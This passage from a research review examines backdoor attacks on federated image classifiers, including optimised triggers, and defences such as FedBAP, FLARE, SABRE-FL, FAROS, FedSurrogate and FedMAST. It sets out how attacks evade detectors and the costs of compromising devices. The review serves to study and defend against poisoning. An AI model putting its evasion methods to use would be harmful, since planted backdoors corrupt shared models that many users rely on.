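The server missed about the same number of updates in each case, so that number doesn't explain the success rates under Multi-Krum. Each missed update may do more to implant an optimised trigger, which needs a smaller change to the shared model.

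Another reason is that the trigger may work without any change to the model. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers such as IBA's had success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker began poisoning its copy of the model. To that extent, the trigger was a universal adversarial perturbation, as DOPA's was. Even a detector that rejects every malicious update would not reduce this part of the success rate.

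Separating the two effects requires a control. The experimenter runs the federation twice, from the same starting weights and with the same choice of clients in every round. In one run the malicious clients attack, and in the other they train honestly. Applying the finished trigger $\delta$ to both models shows what the poisoning contributed:

$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{ASR}(w_{\text{attacked}},\delta)-\mathrm{ASR}(w_{\text{clean}},\delta)$$

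Suppose an optimised trigger works on 100% of pictures in the attacked model and 60% in the clean one, a gain of 40 points. A fixed pattern that works on 58% in the attacked model and 1% in the clean one has a gain of 57 points. The optimised attack is more dangerous, although the backdoor adds more to the fixed pattern's success rate.

This control can underestimate what an attacker could do without poisoning, because the attacker optimised the trigger for the attacked model. In a stricter version, the client sends honest updates throughout and optimises a new trigger on each clean model it receives. If this works as well as poisoning the model, inspecting updates is useless against the attack, because the updates don't need to contain anything malicious.

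Two studies described earlier ran the simpler control on CIFAR-10. In Qin and colleagues' tests, DOPA's finished trigger worked at least as well on a clean model as in a federation protected by Krum, so poisoning showed no sign of helping there. Hao and colleagues' triggers gained only about 11 points from poisoning.

Zhu and colleagues report no such test for SPA, so either explanation could account for its results under Multi-Krum and FLAME. The measurement in BackFed isn't a full control either, because it predates the poisoning and doesn't show how the finished trigger would perform on a clean model.

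BackFed's other results give some idea of how much poisoning contributed to the attacks' success. After an attack ends, honest training should gradually remove what the attacker planted, while a weakness that comes from honest training should remain. With the median as the aggregation rule, A3FL's success rate was 98.9% at the end of the attack but fell below 50% within about 90 rounds. With Krum, it fell below 50% after three rounds. Most of A3FL's success in the median test therefore seems to have come from poisoning. IBA's success rate stayed above 50% for all 299 recorded rounds under plain averaging and six of the seven other rules. Under the seventh, Robust LR, it fell below 50% after 68 rounds.

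BackdoorIndicator rejected almost every update from honest and malicious clients alike, so the shared model should have stayed close to its state before the attack. That makes this test close to a control, though an accidental one. A3FL's trigger worked on only 17.2% of pictures, while IBA's worked on all of them. This suggests that IBA, which can alter the whole picture, depends much more on weaknesses already in the model than A3FL, which uses a small patch. The comparison is not conclusive, because about two of IBA's malicious updates would have been accepted, and an accepted malicious update has a large effect when the server rejects nearly all the others.

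If this reading is right, better detectors would help much more against A3FL than against IBA. Dao and colleagues call for aggregation rules that make the shared model more robust, because rejecting malicious updates cannot remove a weakness that honest clients' training created.

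## Experiments by the designers of defences

Some recent defences have honest clients train the shared model to resist triggers. Others still try to find the malicious clients, by comparing the features that clients' models compute or by looking for traces of an attack in the structure of clients' updates. The designers report good results for all of these defences, but few tested them against an optimised trigger.

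### Training honest clients to ignore triggers

In *FLIP*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) studied how hardening honest clients affects the shared model. Their defence does not require anyone to identify the attacker. Honest clients search for triggers by inversion, stamp the patterns they find on their own images, and train on the stamped images with the true labels.

Suppose one of ten clients trains on stamped cats labelled "bird", while the other nine have found the same stamp and train on stamped cats labelled "cat". If all ten count equally, the combined loss on a stamped cat is

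$$-9\log p_{\text{cat}}-\log p_{\text{bird}}$$

which is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "bird" 0.1. The backdoor fails even though the malicious client takes part in every round. If the honest clients have found the wrong stamp, however, their training may do nothing to oppose the backdoor.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, rely more on finding the trigger's position than its exact pixels. Halfway through training, each client runs an inversion for every class and keeps the smallest mask whose trigger works on at least 90% of its pictures. The server averages the clients' masks and rounds each position to 0 or 1. Each client then fills the masked region with a pattern $q$ that turns the features as far as possible from those of the clean picture:

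$$\min_q\;\sum_x\cos\big(\phi(x\oplus q),\,\phi(x)\big)$$

This is the kind of push loss that attackers use, and EDBA minimises the same expression for class scores. From then on, clients train on stamped pictures with their true labels before their ordinary training. The server raises a multiplier on the stamped pictures' loss to keep the hardening strong as the model adapts. The defence could in principle work under secure aggregation, because the server needs only averages of the clients' updates, masks and losses.

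Yan and colleagues tested their defence on CIFAR-10, with the data distributed unevenly among 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round. Every trigger was a 5 × 5 pixel patch. The LP attack poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor. The table gives average attack success rates over the last 20 rounds.

| Defence | Fixed pattern | LP | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
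| None | 97.9% | 91.3% | 100% |
| FLIP | 4.4% | 8.6% | 100% |
| FedBAP | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

FLIP stopped the fixed pattern but had no effect on A3FL. A likely reason is that A3FL refits its pixels to each new model, so a pattern that honest clients have recovered soon goes out of date. A3FL also prepares its trigger for a copy of the model that has learned to resist it, which is what hardening produces. FedBAP avoids this problem because A3FL changes the pixels inside its square but not the square's position. When Yan and colleagues filled the masked region with random values instead of an optimised pattern, the fixed trigger's success rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. The position therefore seems to matter more than the pattern.

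The strength of the hardening mattered far more than the pattern. Without the adaptive multiplier, the fixed trigger still succeeded on 97.3% of pictures. The right strength also depended on the attack, and a real server would not know which attack it faced. In the tests with more malicious clients, Yan and colleagues made the multiplier's steps 1.5 times as large against LP and three times as large against A3FL. With 40% malicious clients, A3FL's backdoor returned when the steps were smaller, and clean accuracy dropped noticeably when they were larger.

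FedBAP rejects no updates, so it has no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy under A3FL from 86.2% to 89.3%, which Yan and colleagues credit to the robust training. But hardening adds ten passes over each client's data to the usual two, and the undefended model did not get this extra training. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.2 points. With 30% of clients malicious, the attack success rates there were 0.4% or less for a fixed pattern, A3FL and CerP. These averages cannot cover the last 20 rounds, as the CIFAR-10 averages do, because hardening began only 15 rounds before the end.

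None of the simulated attackers knew about the defence. Clients compute the mask only once, so an informed attacker could move its square afterwards, or start the attack after that round so that clients have no trigger to find when they compute the mask. The published algorithm also has every selected client run the hardening step. A real attacker would skip this step, so if the simulated attackers ran it, the results are too favourable to the defence.

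Defences can also use trigger inversion to reject updates. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) applies this to federations without a server, where participants exchange models directly. Each participant inverts a trigger from every model it receives and rejects the model if enough of the sender's other neighbours have recovered a similar pattern. Uneven data cause many false alarms, but the false patterns tend to differ between participants. The defence reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7%, with clean accuracy within 5 points of that achieved by a defence given the attackers' identities.

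Biswas and colleagues focus on small patches in one place and assume that all attackers share one trigger. Agreement between neighbours may also be a less reliable sign of poisoning when a model has a universal adversarial perturbation. The perturbation reflects a weakness in the model itself, so several neighbours might recover it from an honest client's update.

### Triggers that need no poisoning

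In principle, hardening should also weaken triggers that work on a clean model. Unlike ordinary training, training on perturbed pictures with their true labels penalises the model for being misled by a universal adversarial perturbation. But the protection may extend only to the kind of change that clients train on. FedBAP's mask replaces pixels, so a mask over the whole picture would leave nothing to classify. To resist the faint whole-image triggers of IBA or SPA, clients would have to train on faint whole-image changes instead.

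FedBAP's success against A3FL is inconclusive, because A3FL's patch seems to have depended on poisoning in these tests. When Yan and colleagues gave all clients similar data, A3FL succeeded on 3.9% of pictures under FLAME and 4.9% under Multi-Krum, close to the fixed pattern's 3.5% under each. Rejecting updates would not have stopped a patch that already worked on a clean model. In the SPA experiments, however, FLAME hardly affected A3FL.

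Yan and colleagues do not report hardening a model in a federation with no attackers, then optimising a new trigger on it and on an ordinary model. This would directly test whether hardening is useful against attacks that no inspection of updates can stop. If it is, the trigger should work much less often on the hardened model.

### Comparing features instead of weights

In *FLARE*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) have the server run each client's model on about ten pictures, which a trusted client could supply, and compare the features. They observed that poisoned models' features diverge from honest models' features even when the weights are very close.

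To compare two models, the server computes the maximum mean discrepancy between their sets of feature vectors. If $r$ and $r'$ come from one model and $s$ and $s'$ from the other, its square is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(r,r')+\mathbb{E}\,k(s,s')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,s)$$

where $k$ is a measure of similarity, usually one that shrinks with distance. The result is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. Clients whose models are often among the nearest neighbours of others get more trust, and the server weights their updates accordingly. This requires an honest majority.

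Wang and colleagues report that FLARE reduces the success of both backdoors and attacks on general accuracy more than earlier defences do. The backdoor attackers in their experiments keep the malicious weights close to honest ones but leave the features free to differ. SPA does the opposite, because its utility loss keeps the features of clean images close to those the shared model produces. Since the images FLARE uses contain no trigger, it would probably miss the shift in the features of triggered images. It might still detect SPA if the attack's clean features moved less than those of honest clients, but that would be a different signal from the one FLARE's designers observed.

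Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, tested a defence on a trigger that explicitly moves features towards the target class. Their clients share CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns pictures and captions into vectors, called embeddings, in one common space. CLIP itself stays frozen, and the clients train only a prompt $V$, a few vectors placed before each class name. The predicted class is the one whose name has the embedding closest in angle to the picture's:

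$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\,g(V,c)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the picture's embedding and $g(V,c)$ is the embedding of the prompt with class name $c$. The attacker cannot retrain $\phi$, so the trigger alone has to move the picture's embedding. Khan and colleagues optimise faint noise that moves it towards the embedding of the prompt with the target class's name, while each malicious client trains its prompt on the altered pictures.

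For the defence, they add such noise to pictures from a separate dataset and train a small network to tell clean embeddings from altered ones. Clients must send the server the embeddings of their training pictures as well as their prompts. In each round, the server excludes the clients with the most suspicious embeddings. With a quarter of the clients malicious, the triggers had these success rates:

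| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Food | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy changed by −1.3 to +0.6 points. The low success rates suggest that this trigger needed poisoned prompts to work, even though it was optimised. FLAME, which does not inspect embeddings, also stopped most of the attacks. The attack was fairly weak to begin with on four of the five datasets.

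Khan and colleagues argue that a change in the embedding large enough to fool the model is also large enough to detect. They assume that each altered picture lies at least some minimum distance from its own clean version, but the detector receives only the altered picture. If a cat's embedding moved into the middle of the embeddings of genuine birds, it would be far from where it started and still look like a bird's. In their maps, clean and altered pictures do form separate groups. One reason may be that the trigger is designed to move embeddings towards that of the target's name, which need not lie among those of genuine pictures. A trigger designed to move them towards the embeddings of genuine pictures, as SPA's is, would be a harder test.

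The detector also had the unusual advantage of being trained on triggers made by the same method the attackers used. It worked on datasets it had not seen, but Khan and colleagues did not test it on another kind of trigger. It failed on the aircraft pictures when the data were very uneven across clients, with the attack succeeding 83.9% of the time at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and 89.6% at 0.1. The server was told how many clients to exclude, so the main results do not show how often it would flag honest clients if it had to decide that number itself. The experiments also did not include an attacker that adapted to the defence. A malicious client could send the embeddings of clean pictures with a prompt it had trained on poisoned ones.

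### Traces in the structure of updates

Three defences from 2026 look for patterns in the updates themselves, and all three need the server to see each update separately. *FAROS*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), extends an earlier defence called Scope, which exaggerates the largest entries of each update before comparing updates. It raises the size of every entry to a power $\varphi$ and keeps its sign. With $\varphi=2$, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger one goes from three times the smaller to nine times. Scope uses a fixed power, while FAROS chooses a new one each round:

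$$\varphi_t=1+(\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t}$$

$D_t$ measures how much the updates vary in direction, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the power falls as they vary more. When updates are similar, FAROS amplifies their differences strongly in case a disguised one is among them. When they vary widely, it amplifies the differences less to avoid penalising honest clients with unusual data. The server then averages a small group of closely matching updates and keeps a set number of clients whose updates are nearest to that average.

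Hu and colleagues tested FAROS against model replacement, a version of it that penalises unusual weights, and an attack that uses rare pictures instead of a trigger and limits the size of its update. None of these attacks optimises a trigger. The main table lists attack success rates between 0.5% and 3.8%, but the text gives 4.7% and 5.8% for two results listed there as 2.7% and 3.8%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 2.3 points on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate and did not test an attacker who knew about FAROS.

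*FedSurrogate*, by Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), clusters clients using only the layers where their updates differ most. For each layer, the server averages $1-\cos$ over all pairs of updates, then selects the five layers with the highest values relative to the median. A second check uses scores from several rounds to clear honest clients that the clustering flagged and catch attackers that it missed. The server keeps a suspect's update but replaces the suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3.

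In the written description of the second check, honest clients score high, but the rule removes high scorers from the trusted group and rescues low scorers. Either the scoring or the rule must be stated backwards.

With 20 clients, four of them malicious, FedSurrogate kept attack success at or below 2.1% on four datasets. It wrongly flagged 1.1% to 9.1% of honest clients, compared with about 32% for FLAME. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. All the triggers were fixed patches of 3 × 3 pixels, and attackers planted them using ordinary poisoning, DBA or Neurotoxin. The LP attack was harder to distinguish from honest training. It raised the share of honest clients wrongly flagged on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%, although it succeeded on only 1.1% of images. The defence failed when 45% of clients were malicious, and attack success reached 74.9%.

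Abacha and colleagues also designed two attacks in which the malicious client has full knowledge of the defence. In one, the client trains an honest model and then penalises any difference in direction, layer by layer, between its malicious update and the honest one. In the other, the client puts the backdoor only into the layers where the malicious and honest updates agree best. Neither attack succeeded on more than 2.5% of pictures. Both disguised the update but kept a fixed trigger, so the client had to teach the model the whole response to an unfamiliar patch.

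Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, combine many weaker signals in a defence called FedMAST. The server measures 22 properties of each update, such as its length, its direction relative to the others and how much of the change falls in the last layer. It expresses each value as a distance from the round's median, much as *Neural Cleanse* does with mask sizes. Some properties come in pairs that an attacker would find hard to disguise together. If an update's distances on such a pair are $z_a$ and $z_b$, the joint score is

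$$\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$$

so an update that is moderately unusual on both, at 2.5 each, gets 3.5. The server compares such scores within the round and with earlier rounds, and flags a client when at least two of three kinds of evidence exceed their thresholds.

A separate test is meant to detect small changes that always go the same way. It measures how evenly each update spreads over the singular directions of the later layers, then keeps a running average for each client, weighting the past average by 0.7 and the new score by 0.3. This requires the server to recognise clients from one round to the next. A malicious client that scores 1 every time stays at 1, while an honest client that alternates between 1 and −1 is at about 0.37 after five appearances, below the 0.5 needed for a flag.

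This test flagged 89% of the updates from LGA, an attack that aligns its update with honest ones in every layer, while no other kind of evidence flagged more than 1.8%. Removing the test raised attack success during the attack from 1.2% to 24.1%. LGA may be the best available guide to how well FedMAST would work against an optimised trigger, since both LGA and such a trigger should produce ordinary-looking updates, but LGA aligns weight changes rather than features.

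Under FedMAST, six attacks on CIFAR-10 had success rates between 0.9% and 2.6%. The six did not include A3FL, CerP, IBA or SPA. Subramanian and colleagues also built an attacker that knew the method but not the server's current thresholds or stored history. It weakened its changes to the important layers, added noise to the others and matched the length of honest updates. FedMAST rejected all its updates, and the attack succeeded on about 1% of pictures, compared with 26.2% under FLAME.

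FedMAST had more false alarms than FedSurrogate, rejecting 4% to 24% of honest updates in the main tests and up to 29% in tests with more uneven data. Five groups of client data supplied only 6.5% of the honest updates but accounted for a third of the wrongful rejections, and the server rejected 69% of their updates. Average accuracy barely reflects these rejections, and in the LGA test it fell by only half a point during the attack. FedMAST's model classified 94% to 96% of clean pictures correctly with only 0.27 million weights, while FedSurrogate's undefended ResNet-18, a much larger network, reached about 90%, so the two papers' accuracy figures are hard to compare.

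In most tests, FedMAST began with a record of 50 rounds known to be free of attacks. When it had no such record and was attacked from the first round, it accepted malicious updates for two rounds, and attack success reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 later malicious updates.

### Which triggers the tests included

The table compares the five defences from 2025 and 2026 that protect federations that have a server. False alarms are the share of honest updates that the server rejected or flagged. Changes in clean accuracy are relative to plain averaging in the same test.

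| Defence | Optimised trigger in the tests | Attacker knew the defence | ASR | False alarms | Clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBAP | A3FL and CerP | No | 0.1–3.1% | None, as it rejects nobody | −2.2 to +9.0 |
| SABRE-FL | Its designers' own | No | 1.1–7.6%, but up to 89.6% with very uneven data | Number of exclusions set in advance | −1.3 to +0.6 |
| FAROS | None | No | 0.5–3.8% | Not reported | −2.3 to −0.1 |
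| FedSurrogate | None | Yes | 0.1–2.5% | 1.1–16.4% | −3.2 to 0 |
| FedMAST | Not A3FL, CerP, IBA or SPA | Partly | 0.9–2.6% | 4–29% | No attack-free baseline |

None of these papers tests its defence against SPA or any other attack that trains the client's model to align features. SABRE-FL's trigger comes closest, but it aligns features only by changing the image, in a frozen network. FLIP and FLARE appeared before SPA. The results for SPA under six defences therefore come from its own designers, and those defences are all older than the ones in the table.

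None of the defence-aware attackers in the FedSurrogate and FedMAST papers optimised the trigger first and then disguised the update. An attacker who knows the defence would have good reason to do both, since optimised triggers succeeded in Zhu and colleagues' experiments where disguising the update alone had failed. A test of that combination would also need the control on an unpoisoned model.

A defence that keeps an attack's success rate low in one simulation may not do so in another. In Abacha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate of a fixed pattern to 1.9%. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the rate under FLAME was 3.5% with even data and 93.4% with uneven data. FLAME received 20 updates per round in Abacha and colleagues' tests but only ten in both of Yan and colleagues' tests, which fits the suspicion that it needs more updates when honest clients differ. A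 new defence can therefore look much better or worse than FLAME depending on the federation its designers simulate.

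## Evidence about deployed systems

The federated attacks described so far ran in simulations, but companies use federated learning in products. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, lists Google's phone keyboard Gboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank. There appears to be no public record of anyone planting a backdoor in such a system. The lack of a record is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful backdoor barely changes ordinary accuracy and only the attacker knows which inputs to try. A company that found one might also not disclose it. Estimates of what an attack would require are more informative.

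### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker who only tampers with the data on devices could reach up to about 0.1% of the clients in a large federation of phones. They consider it feasible for an attacker who breaks into the devices and controls the updates directly to reach about 0.01%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements, and two of the four researchers worked at Google.

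An attacker can stamp a white square on pictures without seeing the model, but optimising a trigger against the model requires its current weights, which the attacker must break into the device to get. By these estimates, an attacker with a fixed pattern could control ten times as many clients as one with an optimised trigger.

The main argument for such low limits is cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade security software and employ engineers to keep up with changes in the federated app. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a team with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach more than 10% of clients, but could probably take over the server as well.

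The table shows what different shares would mean for an app with a billion installations, roughly the number they give for Gboard. The last column assumes that the server draws ten clients at random per round, as in many simulations.

| Attacker's share | Devices needed | Malicious updates expected in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 10 |
| 1% | 10 million | 100 |
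| 10% | 100 million | 1,000 |

A simulation with 100 clients cannot test a share of malicious clients below 1%, because one client is 1% of the total. BackFed's 10% share produced about 300 malicious updates in 300 rounds, whereas a share of 0.01% would produce an average of 0.3. Drawing more clients per round would bring in more malicious updates, but each would have less weight in the average. At low shares, a backdoor would have to survive long stretches of honest training between malicious updates. A3FL's backdoor outlasted 1,000 rounds of honest training, but only after an attack with about 50 malicious updates.

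Later estimates of the share of malicious clients vary widely. *BadSampler* (2024) adopts the ranges from *Back to the Drawing Board*, *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) treats 1% as realistic for most deployments, and *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) considers up to 5% practical. Many defence papers assume only that attackers are a minority, an assumption *SCRUB-FL* (2026) calls standard in the field.

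Part of the disagreement is about whether an attacker can create fake clients. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, in *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), think fake clients could make up more than 10% of clients on poorly protected systems, though not on Gboard or Siri. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app. Controlling 100 genuine clients would then cost $10,000, while 112 fake ones would cost $112.

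Another experiment tested a mixed attack, which used data from a few genuine clients to generate images for many fake ones. The attack aimed to lower overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the server used the median of the updates. With 20% of clients malicious, an attack using 200 genuine clients reduced accuracy to 10.6% and cost $20,000. An attack using one genuine client and 249 fake ones reduced it to 13.3% and cost $250.

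Mozaffari and colleagues did not test backdoors, but a fake client receives the shared weights like any other client and could use them to optimise a trigger. Aligning features with a target class might be harder, because the client may have few or no images of that class. The single genuine client in their test had one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes.

Attackers can also acquire real devices in bulk. According to Monitorul de Galati's *Google demască o reţea de 1,3 milioane de dispozitive Android infectate*, Google found about 1.3 million Android devices on which the manufacturer Videostrong had secretly installed malicious software. Google says the company sold access to criminal groups. In a system of a billion devices, 1.3 million would be 0.13%, a larger share than *Back to the Drawing Board* allows for an attacker who controls devices. However, most of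 the infected devices were TV boxes, which probably would not take part in training a phone keyboard.

When the clients are hospitals or banks, one dishonest member can make up a large share of the federation. Such federations have at most about 100 members, all of which usually take part in every round, so one dishonest member among ten is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this kind of attack unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards give reason to expect few dishonest members, but they do not limit what one could do.

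These limits do not apply to a trigger that works on an unpoisoned model, as DOPA's partly did. The attacker then needs only a copy of the weights, so controlling a single client may be enough.

### Which defences the software offers

Evading a detector also helps an attacker only if the server runs one. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 software platforms for building or simulating federations. All offer plain averaging, and 11 list no protection against poisoning. Only four of the nine industrial platforms list secure aggregation, so on the other five a server could in principle inspect individual updates. The comparison covers what the software offers, but operators may add their own checks.

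If a server only averages updates, an attacker using a fixed pattern has no detector to evade. An optimised trigger could still help by making the attack work with fewer malicious updates, which matters more when the attacker controls few clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that simple defences such as norm clipping are enough in practice. In their experiments, attacks by 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the server used a robust aggregation rule. But those attacks tried to damage the whole model rather than plant a backdoor. A3FL reported almost complete success against norm clipping with the same share of malicious clients, so the conclusion that simple defences are enough doesn't extend to backdoors planted by 1% of clients. It may still hold at 0.01%, which neither A3FL nor BackFed tested.

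Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks, including A3FL and CerP, under conditions they consider practical. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, the server chose clients at random, and some devices were slow or lost their connection. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, but results on tabular data were much less consistent. On one tabular dataset, DBA's split pattern often succeeded at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. Their discussion does not compare optimised triggers with fixed ones. The simulations had only 100 clients, so even the smallest malicious share, 1%, was 100 times the 0.01% estimate.

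### One dishonest client on real software

Shi, Ji and colleagues came closer to a working system in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (2024). They ran an attack on four existing platforms, TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL, using lending records and one malicious client. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all four. The researchers ran these federations themselves, without real users.

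Like IBA and Neurotoxin, the attack changes parts of the model that honest training rarely moves. The malicious client trains only neurons that also respond to the attacker's chosen inputs, which limits the damage to the main task. These inputs are unaltered examples, with no pixel pattern or optimised perturbation. The experiment therefore shows that a client can plant a backdoor through real federated software, but it does not show which kind of trigger works better there.

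FATE and PaddleFL let each client run its own training code, which the attacker can replace. In TensorFlow Federated and PySyft, the server directs the client's training step by step. On these two frameworks, the attacker held back the upload, trained a copy of the model separately, and substituted it for the honestly trained one. The server's control over training slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

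The attack was easier to notice when clients' data differed greatly. In a face-recognition test where all the pictures of each person belonged to one client, accuracy fell by about 21 points in the attack round. Shi and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on a set of handwritten characters. Without a defence, controlling 1% of clients was enough for nearly complete success, because those clients could scale up their updates. Norm clipping raised this to 10%. Shi and colleagues concede that the attack may fail in a federation with millions of participants, because controlling even 1% of them would be impossible or extremely hard.

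Chen and colleagues later argued that a practical attacker should never scale its updates, because scaling can visibly harm ordinary accuracy. This suggests that the 1% result overstates what an attacker could achieve in practice.

Attackers may not need to control any clients if they can access the stored model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without any training. Microsoft has not seen attackers use it. Its researchers say reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals. That would be difficult for a federated model, whose weights legitimately change in every round, unless the operator kept a trusted copy from each round.

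### Deadlines and shared triggers

Dao and colleagues criticise the IBA attack because its malicious clients must train their trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate, however long that takes. If the server has a deadline, the round may close before the poisoned update arrives.

Shi and colleagues found that their attack added less than 30 seconds, while the platforms generally wait up to two minutes by default. If honest training takes 60 seconds on a fast phone and the attack adds 30, both finish before the deadline. On a phone that takes 1.8 times as long, honest training would finish in 108 seconds, but the attack would need 162 and miss the round. Their faster version trains for one pass and looks for suitable neurons only in the last, fully connected layers, which makes it slightly less successful. The attack does not optimise a trigger, so these timings don't show how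 long A3FL or IBA would take on a phone.

An attacker could avoid some of the delay by training IBA's generator between rounds, though on an older copy of the model. An attacker who controls the device could also send the weights to a faster computer. A fixed pixel pattern needs no generator, but the client still has to train on it.

When several clients attack with A3FL or IBA, they must also share the current patch or generator, which Dao and colleagues count as a further burden. In BackFed's simulation, the malicious clients exchange triggers through a common store, but real devices would need a hidden channel to exchange them before the deadline.

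Malicious clients can coordinate on a trigger without sharing much data. A 5 × 5 pixel colour patch has only 75 values, though a trigger generator is a whole neural network. Delay may be the greater problem, since A3FL's malicious clients cannot start training on a new patch until one of them has computed it. Attackers using a fixed pattern can agree on it once, before the attack begins. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, two would rarely be selected for the same small round, so coordination would matter less than the long gaps between attacks.

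### Triggers in front of a camera

A trigger also has to reach the deployed model intact. An attacker who uploads a picture file can change every pixel, but the service may then compress or resize the file. When the target is a road camera or face scanner, the attacker can change only the scene. IBA and FTA calculate a different perturbation for each picture, so the attacker could not calculate it before the camera takes the picture.

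Resizing can remove a faint perturbation, depending on its structure. If the perturbation adds 8 brightness levels to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, averaging the two removes it, but a faint tint over a large area would survive. Compression also discards fine detail, and a camera adds noise and changes in light and angle. An attacker could account for these changes when optimising the trigger, much as Saha and colleagues varied the position of their patch, but the trigger might then have to be stronger and easier to see. The success rates reported for the federated attacks come from triggers added digitally, so they don't settle whether those triggers would survive these changes.

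Sunglasses or a mask should survive these steps better, because they cover many neighbouring pixels. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi studied such triggers in *Color Matters* (2026), changing only the object's colour. They used celebrity photographs in four hair-colour classes and ten clients, two of them malicious. Each malicious client had 300 pictures with the trigger, the same 300 without it, and 400 other clean pictures. Training lasted 200 rounds. The attackers tried to make the model classify black hair as blond, or blond hair as black.

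They ran every combination once with ordinary backdoor training and no defence, and once against the Multi-Krum defence with SABLE, which also separates triggered features from clean ones. The table gives mean attack success rates.

| Object | Hair colour, true → target | Ordinary, black object | Ordinary, white object | SABLE, black object | SABLE, white object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black → blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
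| Mask | Blond → black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses | Black → blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses | Blond → black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The colour closer to the target hair had the higher success rate in all eight comparisons, by 2.8 to 14.3 points. That consistency is more convincing than any single difference. The largest difference is the least certain, because the black mask's success rate under Multi-Krum had a standard deviation of 35.5 points.

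An attacker can gain some of the benefit of optimising a trigger by choosing an object that already resembles the target class. A white mask, for example, may slightly raise the model's score for "blond" even before any poisoning. Herath and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned model makes the same mistake, so the backdoor's contribution is unknown.

The researchers used an image-editing program to add the objects to existing photographs, rather than photographing people wearing them, and discarded pictures with obvious flaws. A real white mask can look grey in shadow, and sunglasses can reflect the sky, which might weaken the match with the target colour. The attackers also made up 20% of the clients. Two dishonest members could reach that share in a small consortium, but in a federation of a billion phones it would take 200 million.
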